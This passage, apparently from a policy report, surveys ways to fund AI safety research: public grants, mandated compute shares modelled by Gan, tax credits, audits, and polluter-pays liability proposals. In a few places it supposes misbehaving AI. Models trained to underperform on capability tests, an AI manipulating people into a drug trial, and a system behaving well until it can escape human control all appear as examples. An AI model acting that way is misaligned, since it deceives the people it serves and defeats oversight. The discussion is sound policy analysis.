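Publicly funded researchers don't have to follow a company's priorities, but they may have to follow a government's. According to the House Science Committee's summary of the 2027 budget, about $11 million of CAISI's proposed increase would pay for evaluating AI systems' abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go towards research, published evaluations and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". "American values" is a political standard that each administration could define differently, whereas a test of whether a model deceives its users would be useful under any president.

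Defence agencies have good reasons to fund research on controlling AI systems, but they may want to keep the findings secret or use them to make weapons more reliable. Secrecy would defeat the main purpose of public funding. University grants that require open publication avoid this problem. Researchers are also less exposed to one government's preferences when several countries fund the field.

Companies that contribute to public funds could gain influence too. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Its share is enough for 12 average grants. Zico Kolter sits on both OpenAI's board and the fund's advisory board. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* denies that the company's money affects the selection process, and says that it pays for more projects from a list that experts had already reviewed.

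OpenAI's contribution can reasonably be defended because the company joined after the fund had set its research questions. That defence does not apply to Anthropic and Amazon, which were partners from the start, although there is no sign that either influenced the awards. The greater risk is that a fund that wants its partners to contribute again will hesitate to support work that might offend them. UK AISI would reduce this risk by publishing each partner's contribution and conditions, and by having people with no ties to the partners choose the projects. A compulsory industry fee would go further, because companies could not withdraw it when they disliked the results.

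### Displacing private money

If a government pays for a project that a donor would otherwise have funded, the project gains nothing, but the donor can spend the money on something else. Total funding for AI safety still rises by the amount of the government's grant unless the donor leaves the field or has no other good project to fund. Public reviewers could also help Coefficient Giving, which is short of staff time, by assessing some of the projects.

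Public money can also attract private money. The Alignment Project's partners added £12 million after its launch, but it is unclear how much of that was new funding for AI safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a partner that joined later, already supported the field and might have spent the same money on other safety work.

Governments should worry more about public money replacing spending by developers. A public programme to make chatbots follow instructions more reliably would pay for work that companies need anyway. OpenAI suggests that developers concentrate on research that requires frontier models and large amounts of compute, while outside researchers explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. This division suits the companies, but it also fits the economic case for public money. Governments should not apply it too strictly, because they still need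 experts who can examine frontier models and check what developers say about them.

Donors now give far more money than these public programmes. They can also approve a large grant within weeks, whereas Congress has not settled CAISI's budget for a fiscal year that began in October. Governments can add most where speed matters less, by funding permanent university posts, shared compute, and institutes that will keep testing models if donors lose interest.

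## Requiring or subsidising safety spending inside AI companies

Frontier developers have the newest models and far more compute than public programmes can offer researchers. Some proposals would therefore leave the money with the developers and change how they use it. A law could require them to devote a minimum share to safety, or tax breaks could make safety work cheaper.

### A third of the research budget

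In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The 25 authors included Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

The third of AI research and development budgets proposed in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" would cover more than AI safety research. It includes supervision, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but also work on reducing bias and on defending society against attacks that use AI. The paper describes a third as comparable to funding for capabilities, although capabilities work could still receive twice as much.

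Even so, a one-third share would be a large increase. If half of Anthropic's computing bill went to research, a third of that half would be about $3 billion a year, compared with about $540 million at the 6% share the company disclosed. Frontier developers may be using roughly $181 billion for research and training, and a third of that would be about $60 billion, more than 30 times the donations expected for 2026. There are too few safety researchers to spend that much well within a year or two, so a third makes more sense as a target to reach in stages.

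The paper does not specify what belongs in the budget, how quickly companies should reach a third, or who would check. OpenAI had made a more specific promise a few months earlier, and the same questions caused problems for it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike. In May 2024 both men left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving the remaining staff of about 25 to other work.

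Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people who knew the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. All of them said the team had never received close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller amount in the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

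Five of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

All the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share of compute at 1 to 2%.

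The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total after two years and just over 1% after four.

OpenAI later told US senators that its 20% compute promise had always covered safety work across the company. Most people had understood the compute to be for the new team, because the original announcement introduced the two together. On OpenAI's reading, it could have refused the team's requests and still kept its promise. Outsiders would need a breakdown of all the company's safety compute to check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

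### Minimum shares of compute

A legal minimum would need exact percentages and someone to check them, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests both. Frontier developers in the United States would have to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities work. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits.

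The main purpose of the AI Futures Project's proposal is to slow AI development, and the safety minimum gives companies a useful way to use the compute this frees. The project would apply the full limits around the time AI can completely automate software engineering, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. Until then, it recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%.

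The government could raise the minimum percentages if AI models improved too quickly. To track progress, auditors would measure the abilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Auditors would also have to look for signs of deliberate underperformance, because a company might train its models to do badly on these tests.

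A developer could also get around the customer minimum by running its model for a friendly outside company, having that company generate training data, and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

It favours a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, over a minimum share of safety spending. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk. Such a limit would reward any measure that made development safer, whereas a minimum share rewards only spending. But risk estimates are subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share is cruder but treats every developer alike. A limit on near-term risk might also give companies little reason to pay for research that takes years.

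Other proposals are less strict. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If companies passed that threshold, incentives would shift resources to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and independent audits, but it requires no such shift in resources and sets no minimum for safety research.

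### Who gives up the compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research. In this paper, a regulator controls how one company divides its compute, whereas his earlier model of the AI race had three competing companies.

The model covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

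Each month brings some hazard that people will permanently lose control of the AI. The hazard rises as the AI becomes more capable and falls as researchers learn how to make it safe. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is:

1 − e^(−H)

At full speed H is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance. More compute for safety speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Compared with learning at full speed, the rate is:

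½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the learning happens regardless of safety spending, for instance when staff study models already in use. Raising safety's share of spending from 5% to 14.8% therefore makes learning only 36% faster.

The regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Gan assumes that customers give up their least valuable uses first, so their share of compute can fall by more than a fifth, from 45% to 35.2%, before they lose that much. In the table, all the extra safety compute comes from customers, and capability research stays at 50%.

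| Rule | Safety share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Same shares throughout | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change, 30% of the way to the final capability | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | more than a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

Early safety spending works better because the knowledge it produces reduces the hazard in every later month, rather than only the last few. Customers also lose less from early spending, because the company has less compute then and its models are less useful.

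If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases H falls by about half.

#### Taking compute from capability research

Slowing capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each advance. Starting from the 14.8% rule, another unit of compute for safety lowers the hazard by 25% more if it is taken from capability research than from customers. But slower research delays the finished AI, and customers wait longer for the compute that research will free up once it is done.

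Whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research depends on how useful the training compute would be to customers once the AI is finished. If they could use nearly all of it immediately, they would lose a lot from a delay and should give up compute instead. If the equipment suited only training, they would lose much less from a delay, and capability research should give up some of its share. The better source changes when customers can use about 63.5% of the company's total compute after the AI is finished.

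When customers' losses are limited to 11.5%, allowing cuts to research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. The effect is larger when the regulator accepts larger losses. At six times that limit, the chance of catastrophe is 30% under the best rule that spares research and 21% under the best rule that also cuts it.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its safety spending should come from its research budget. In Gan's model, research becomes the cheaper source once it takes more than 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's IPO prospectus, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

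#### What the result depends on

The fall from 75% to 51% depends mainly on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan takes his figures from an example by the AI Futures Project in which strict safety rules cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and calculates how quickly researchers would have to learn for that to be true. If they learned only a quarter as quickly, the chance of catastrophe would be 97.9% at full speed and 96.8% with a safety share of 14.5% throughout.

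The model also assumes that the danger ends when the AI is finished, perhaps because an AI that outperforms experts and is still under control can help with later safety problems. If the danger continued at full strength, a constant safety share of 14.5% would leave the chance of catastrophe above 99%. The model represents rivals only by requiring that no stage arrive more than 12 months late, and it assumes the regulator can see exactly how the company uses its compute.

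Gan and the AI Futures Project also make different assumptions about how productive safety research will be over time, which explains why Gan wants safety spending early and the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more valuable late. Gan's main results assume that a month of safety research is as productive at the start as at the end, while the AI Futures Project expects later AI systems to be much better at helping with the research. In Gan's model, rising productivity could justify spending relatively more on safety later only if the work became more than three times as productive over the period. Such an increase is possible, since AI agents have already beaten human researchers on some narrow alignment tasks.

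The formulas also give a rough idea of what the AI Futures Project's minimums would do. The project assumes that a fifth of the safety compute would advance capabilities anyway, so the company would in effect have 10% of its compute for capability research. In Gan's model, progress depends on the square root of research compute, so cutting research from 50% to 10% of compute would lengthen the 18 months to about 28.

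### Tax credits

Subsidies would leave the decision with the company but make safety research cheaper. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel want to rework the tax credits that American companies already get for research and development. According to the abstract on TaxProf Blog, their plan has four mechanisms:

- rewards for companies that do basic or applied research on AI safety
- tax credits for consumers who buy safe AI products
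- tax penalties that increase when companies fail to comply
- public safety research paid for by those penalties.

An automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), compares the consumer credit with tax breaks for energy-efficient products. Companies would have their AI certified for qualities such as data protection and low bias, and buyers of certified products would pay less tax. The credit could help customers who want safe products but can't tell which ones are safe. It would do less to prevent a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, unless certifiers had reliable tests for those risks.

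*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes giving developers a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, including alignment, cybersecurity, bias and data privacy. To qualify, developers would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings and keep a public policy on how they manage risk. The credit would expire after ten years.

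Suppose a developer spent $100 million on qualifying research last year and spends $140 million this year. The memo doesn't make clear whether the 25% applies to everything the company spends or only to the increase:

Credit on all spending: 25% × $140 million = $35 million

Credit on the increase: 25% × $40 million = $10 million

Under the first reading, the extra $40 million of research costs the company only $5 million. But a company that increased its spending by $1 million, to $101 million, would still receive $25.25 million, almost all of it for research it was already doing. The second reading wastes less public money but rewards each increase only once. If the company kept spending $140 million a year for ten years, it would get one $10 million credit for $400 million of extra research.

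The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50% of a safety researcher's salary from their taxable profit. A tax deduction is usually worth less than a credit of the same percentage. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, an extra deduction of $300,000 on a $600,000 salary would save a company $63,000, while even a 25% credit would save it $150,000. The post describes the idea as having more problems than benefits so far.

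A 25% credit may be too small for the research that companies have least reason to fund. If a safety method costs $100 million to develop and saves each of five developers $30 million, the credit reduces the cost to $75 million, still far more than any one company would gain. The credit would have to cover at least 70% of the cost before a company would fund the work alone. A loss-making developer may also owe no tax, so it would gain nothing for now unless the government paid the credit in cash.

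Competition weakens the credit further. In Gan's model of the race, a company that moves one percentage point of its compute out of capabilities research gives up about $1.8 billion in expected winnings, as well as $270 million worth of compute. A 25% credit on that compute would return about $68 million, or 3% of the total cost. Requiring every developer to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety would avoid most of this problem, because rivals would have to move compute too. Foreign competitors not covered by the law would still gain an advantage.

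### Relabelled work and audits

Minimum shares and tax credits both give companies a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research. One project can easily serve both safety and capabilities, as RLHF does, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be such a mixture. One of the eight areas in ARI's memo is effective interaction between people and AI, which could cover much of chatbot design. The developer in the example would collect the same credit if it moved $40 million of product research into its safety accounts and spent nothing more.

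A safety minimum could even speed up AI development if companies relabelled capability research as safety work. Suppose a company diverted 9.8% of its compute from serving customers, as in Gan's 14.8% rule, but used all of it for capability research. By his formula, development would take 17 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project's plan limits this effect by reserving 70% of compute for customers. Even if a company secretly used the whole 25% safety share for capabilities, development would take about 21 months.

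Existing records are too rough for an audit. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its prospectus. Its figure of 6% for safety relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic left out work that served safety and capabilities equally, but a company that had to meet a legal minimum for safety spending would have an incentive to count such work as safety.

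AI Futures Project would rely mainly on publication to keep companies from using compute set aside for safety on capabilities work. Auditors would check that a company had published its results and, with some exceptions, its code, so they would not have to decide whether each experiment was about safety. A company that used the compute for capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so.

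Publication also has drawbacks. Researchers who want to run safety experiments on the company's newest model will avoid doing so if they then have to reveal how it works. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow approved exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more. But every exception makes it easier to hide capabilities work. If companies did publish capabilities findings, competitors could use them, including those in countries without similar rules.

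Even if it has to publish the results, a company could fill its quota with large experiments that produce little useful knowledge. A compute minimum makes this more likely, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic notes in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Donating compute to outside researchers would help, since many of them have good ideas but not enough chips to pursue them.

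Alternatively, auditors could judge the work itself. With the same access as employees, they would check that each project was really about safety and estimate how much it had helped the company's own models. If it had helped a lot, the government could adjust the minimum. This would let companies keep their secrets, but the auditors would need to understand the research almost as well as the people doing it.

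Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's. They will check measurements such as how the company divides its compute. This is a useful trial of the method, although Anthropic designed the measurements itself and faces no penalty for a low figure.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would check claims for tax credits. The summary of Eyal and Arbel's article notes that the IRS already judges whether companies' research qualifies for tax relief, and suggests that companies submit detailed records of their safety work. But the IRS has little experience in deciding whether research makes AI safer. The summary also suggests using industry benchmarks, which is risky because scores on many safety tests rise when a company simply trains a bigger model.

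Governments could also pay for results. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. A developer couldn't win a prize by relabelling other spending as safety spending, but the government would need a good test of success, and much exploratory research still lacks one.

A company that spends honestly on safety may still not act on what it learns. ARI's memo cites reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests for its GPT-4o model in 2024 to keep its lead over competitors, and that a later internal analysis found the model more persuasive than the company's standards allowed. The testers seem to have lacked time, and neither a tax credit nor a minimum budget would have given them more.

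The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5% of all compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The rules could then become stricter as auditors learned which exceptions companies misused. Even 5% might require Anthropic to increase its share. Its 6% is a share of research compute, so if research takes 73% of the company's total compute, safety gets about 4.4% of the total.

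## Liability modelled on pollution law

Minimum budgets and tax credits are meant to influence how much a company spends on safety. Liability law makes the company pay when its product does harm and lets it decide how to prevent that harm. Several proposals for AI borrow pollution law's polluter-pays principle, under which whoever causes pollution pays to prevent it and repair the damage. Developers who expected to pay for the harm their models do would have a reason to prevent it, including through safety research.

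### From waste dumps to greenhouse gases

The best-known American example is the Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980 to clean up sites contaminated with toxic waste. The government can charge the cleanup to a site's current owner, its owner when the waste arrived, the companies that sent waste there and the hauliers that chose the site. Liability is strict, so a company pays even if it was not careless. It is also retroactive, so it covers dumping that was legal at the time.

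Each company that polluted a site can often be held liable for the whole cleanup, which protects the public when some of the others have gone bankrupt. Suppose three companies dumped waste at a site that costs $30 million to clean up, and two of them no longer exist. If nobody can separate the effects of their waste, the government can recover the full $30 million from the remaining company, even if it dumped only a tenth of the waste.

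In 2024 Vermont applied the polluter-pays principle to climate change. Its Climate Superfund Act covers companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions, and charges each a share of the state's climate costs in proportion to its emissions. WTOP News' *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state acted after catastrophic floods in 2023 and would spend the money on projects such as better storm drains, sewage plants and roads. New York passed a similar law later in 2024, which set total charges at $75 billion over 25 years. A company responsible for a tenth of the covered emissions would have owed $7.5 billion, or $300 million a year.

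Two federal judges have since struck down New York's law, one on 31 August 2026 and the other on 23 September. According to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026), both held that the federal Clean Air Act bars states from charging companies for emissions across the country, and that charging for foreign production intrudes on foreign policy. New York gave notice of appeal in both cases on 23 October.

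Vermont's law remains in force while a court considers a separate challenge. Both New York judges relied on a 2021 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers both states. The law firm Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026) treats their decisions as a sign of how the Vermont case may end.

The Supreme Court may settle part of the question first. On 5 October it heard a case in which Boulder, Colorado, is suing two oil companies for climate damage under state law. Only eight justices are taking part, and a tie would let Boulder's case proceed, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The Court could also decide that the case reached it too early, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*. The decision was still pending on 20 November, when Andrée, Christensen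 and Paul (2026) wrote in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* that it could affect whether New York's law survives.

These rulings would not automatically invalidate a state law on AI, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI comparable to the Clean Air Act. Congress could still override some state laws, as the draft Great American AI Act would. A federal AI Superfund would avoid this conflict between state and federal law.

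Part of the judges' reasoning still poses a problem for AI liability laws. New York argued that its law only sought compensation for past emissions, but Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* reports that the second judge saw strict liability for worldwide emissions as regulation in practice. Advocates of AI liability openly want it to change how developers behave, so a state would struggle to make the same argument. The judges also left several constitutional objections undecided, including due process and excessive fines, which AI companies could raise too.

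### An AI Superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund* (2024), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier drew on Vermont's law to suggest that states charge AI developers for the public cost of recovering from harm that their models helped to cause. His main example is a rise in cyberattacks over five years.

A state would first have to show how much harm there was. Suppose recovering from cyberattacks used to cost its public bodies $200 million a year and now costs $300 million. Some of the extra $100 million may have nothing to do with AI, for instance if the state has put more of its services online. AI also helps defenders, which could hide some of the harm it does.

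Investigators would then have to trace part of the increase to AI, which Frazier calls "a big assumption". They may find the malicious code but not the conversation in which a chatbot helped write it, and a skilled attacker might have managed without the chatbot. Suppose they attribute $40 million to AI.

Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than people expect, because a handful of companies make the most advanced and popular models. He does not propose a formula, but the number of users would be an obvious basis. If four developers had 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of users, they would owe $20 million, $12 million, $6 million and $2 million of a $40 million bill.

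Charging developers in proportion to their users would do little to reward safety. Suppose the smallest developer has weak safeguards and attackers used its model for half of the damage. It would pay $2 million for $20 million of harm. If it fixed its safeguards and those attacks stopped, its bill would fall by $1 million, while its three competitors would save $19 million between them.

The climate laws largely avoid this problem because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The harm from a million chatbot users depends on who they are and what the model will do for them. Charging each developer for the attacks that used its model would be fairer and give it a better incentive to prevent them, but it would require the detailed tracing that a shared fund is meant to avoid.

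Finally, the state would have to collect the money. Frazier expects companies to fight Vermont's charges in court for months or years, and AI developers would probably do the same. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States might never pay. Even a successful fund would repay only public spending, so a private company that lost money in an attack would still have to sue.

Frazier would also charge large companies that replace workers with AI too quickly, to help pay for retraining and support. Economists would have to separate AI from every other cause of unemployment, and the charge would have little to do with making AI systems safe.

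### Strict liability and near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would rely on lawsuits by people harmed by AI. Under American law, their clearest route is a negligence claim, which requires proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts usually judge reasonable care narrowly. After a car accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

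Weil therefore expects a developer that ran all the standard tests to escape liability if someone tricks its model into running an internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. He wants courts to treat developing frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The developer would then pay for foreseeable harm no matter how careful it had been.

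Strict liability gives developers more reason to fund safety research than negligence law does. Under negligence law, a developer that already follows standard practice gains little legal protection by inventing something better. Under strict liability, any method that prevents harm saves the developer money, even if nobody else uses it yet.

Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of losses larger than the company can pay. Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial has trouble finding participants, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries. But a system that deceives people against its developer's wishes might have done something much worse, so the court would also charge the company for the risk of a catastrophe too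 large to compensate.

To see how this works, take the earlier example of a $5 trillion accident and a company that can lose at most $400 billion. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of the accident:

Expected harm to society: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

Expected loss to the company: 0.001 × $400 billion = $400 million

Punitive damages have to supply the missing $4.6 billion. If there are N near misses for every catastrophe, the right award in each near miss is:

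($5 trillion − $400 billion) / N

If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the company should expect one near miss from this release and an award of $4.6 billion. The table shows the results if near misses are rarer.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed in each | Award the company can pay | Company's total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion | $5 billion |
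| 100 | $46 billion | $46 billion | $5 billion |
| 10 | $460 billion | $400 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 1 | $4.6 trillion | $400 billion | $0.8 billion |

Even with ten near misses per catastrophe, the company would face most of the cost of a $5 trillion accident but little more than a quarter of the cost of a $16 trillion one. Under Weil's own rule, if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times what a company can insure. If this company can insure $400 billion, the limit is $400 trillion. Human extinction, valued at only $1 million a person, would cost about $8 quadrillion, 20 times as much.

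The calculation also requires a court to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, a number nobody has because no catastrophe has happened yet. Weil wants technical safety researchers to develop ways of assessing such risks, but until they do, two courts could reasonably make awards that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the drug trial caused $10 million of injuries, a punitive award of $4.6 billion would be 460 times the compensation. The plaintiffs could argue that the court should also consider the potential harm, but the developer would have strong grounds for appeal.

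Near misses may also be rarest for the systems that worry researchers most. As Weil notes, a system that understood its situation better than the one in the drug trial might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Courts would have nothing to punish before then.

### Making developers insure

Smaller developers could go bankrupt over much more ordinary accidents. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets sells a model that has a 1% chance each year of doing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $500,000, because it can't lose more than its assets. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when people can cause more damage than they can pay for.

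If the law required $2 billion of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $20 million a year to break even. A safety measure that halved the risk would then save the start-up about $10 million a year in premiums, compared with $250,000 without insurance. The requirement would also keep a developer off the market if it could not find affordable cover for its model.

Premiums reward safety only if insurers can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. If they charged similar models the same premium, a developer would save nothing by making its own safer. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but AI insurers would have to rely heavily on tests of the models. Regulators would need similar tests because, as Weil points out, they must estimate the most harm a system is likely to do before they can decide how much insurance to require.

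Insurers might pay for some safety research. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. An insurer that covers several AI developers gains when any of them adopts a safer method, so it gets more of the benefit of shared research than a single developer does.

The largest losses would still be uninsurable. Insurers depend on most customers not claiming at once, but one flaw in a popular model could harm people in many places on the same day. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry can owe after an accident and makes it easier for victims to claim. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation. A cap would weaken the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, since the company would owe nothing for damage above the limit.

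### How far AI resembles pollution

When Congress passed the Superfund law, the waste was already in the ground, so officials could measure it and estimate the cost of removing it. Much of the harm that AI safety researchers fear has not happened and may never happen. A charge for actual damage raises nothing until that damage occurs. This spares developers from paying for exaggerated fears, but if the fears are justified, the money will come too late.

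AI law has one advantage over climate law because legislators can act before most of the damage occurs. Frazier lists retroactive punishment among the legal doubts about Vermont's law. A liability law that applied only to future AI models would mostly avoid that objection and give developers time to respond.

Harm from pollution and AI can be hard to trace to its source. In the Vermont case, a Justice Department lawyer argued that nobody can connect oil from Texas or Saudi Arabia with a particular flood. AI harm is sometimes easier to trace. OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also keep records of what customers ask it to do, but those records don't exist when an attacker downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and runs it privately.

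Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. Weil accepts that nobody could bring an ordinary lawsuit over election interference or misinformation by AI systems. A victim also could not sue a developer for publishing research that helped competitors catch up and made the whole industry rush, even if that made an accident more likely.

Misuse of AI models makes blame even harder to assign. Climate superfund laws already charge producers for fuel that their customers burn, but those customers are using the fuel as intended, whereas developers usually forbid cyberattacks and try to block them. Frazier compares developers with car makers, which are not liable for a crash caused entirely by the driver but are liable for a defective car. By that standard, a model that anyone can easily get to help with an attack is defective. It is less clear what a developer should owe when an expert spends weeks defeating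 good safeguards.

Boulder accuses the oil companies of deceiving the public about climate change, whereas AI developers have been unusually open about the dangers of their products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Such warnings would make it harder to accuse a developer of concealment, but they could help a victim show that the harm was foreseeable.

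No one could sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could also leave the legal system unable to function. This problem rarely arises in pollution law, because even a terrible spill leaves people who can sue. If near misses turn out too rare for punitive damages to work, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for new medicines.

### Less liability in return for oversight

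In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants private bodies to try different approaches and compete. His list of possible safeguards includes research on alignment and control methods, so certification could lead to safety research more directly than a lawsuit would. A certifier could also pass safety findings between developers that worry about breaking competition law by sharing them directly.

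The disadvantage is that someone harmed by misuse might be able to sue only the criminal, who may have no money. Certified developers would also have less reason to do more than the certifier required. Competing certifiers might attract customers by being lenient, a danger Ball tries to guard against.

Weil and Ball disagree mainly about whether anyone can recognise adequate precautions. Weil objects that following "best practices" may not protect the public, because alignment is still unsolved. Ball doubts that researchers will ever solve it perfectly, but expects oversight to improve safety gradually. Ball's liability shield seems better suited to familiar kinds of misuse, such as fraud, where a certifier can check safeguards against known methods. It would be riskier for new dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

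The shield covers misuse by customers, so it might not protect a developer whose model did harm on its own. Legislators could therefore combine the two proposals by protecting certified developers from some misuse claims and holding them strictly liable when their systems act against instructions.

### Proposals in Parliament and Congress

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety rules. It proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and rights and remedies for the public. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, as part of a plan that includes "a clear liability regime".

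The committee also wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with power to pause dangerous training and to delay or ban a model's release. The regulator would need its own budget, funded by taxpayers or the companies it oversees. Unlike a court awarding damages, it could act before anyone was hurt. But the committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Regulators and victims could therefore struggle to enforce a decision against them.

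In the United States, Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have gone further and called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue that this liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.

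Neither proposal is law, and President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, could veto a bill even if the new Democratic Congress passed one. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan AI legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### From damages to research

Liability requires developers to compensate victims, while Vermont's fund would pay for public works. It leads to research only if a company decides that research is a good way to avoid paying. A developer worried about lawsuits might also restrict who can use a model, delay its release or move to a country with weaker laws. Restrictions and delays could make people safer, but they would not produce new safety methods for others to use.

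Liability can still make some research profitable. The safety method in the earlier example cost $100 million and saved each of five developers $30 million. Suppose it prevented $120 million of harm at each developer, but the developers bore only a quarter of that. If they had to pay for all of it, each would save $120 million by using the method, and any one of them could profitably fund the work.

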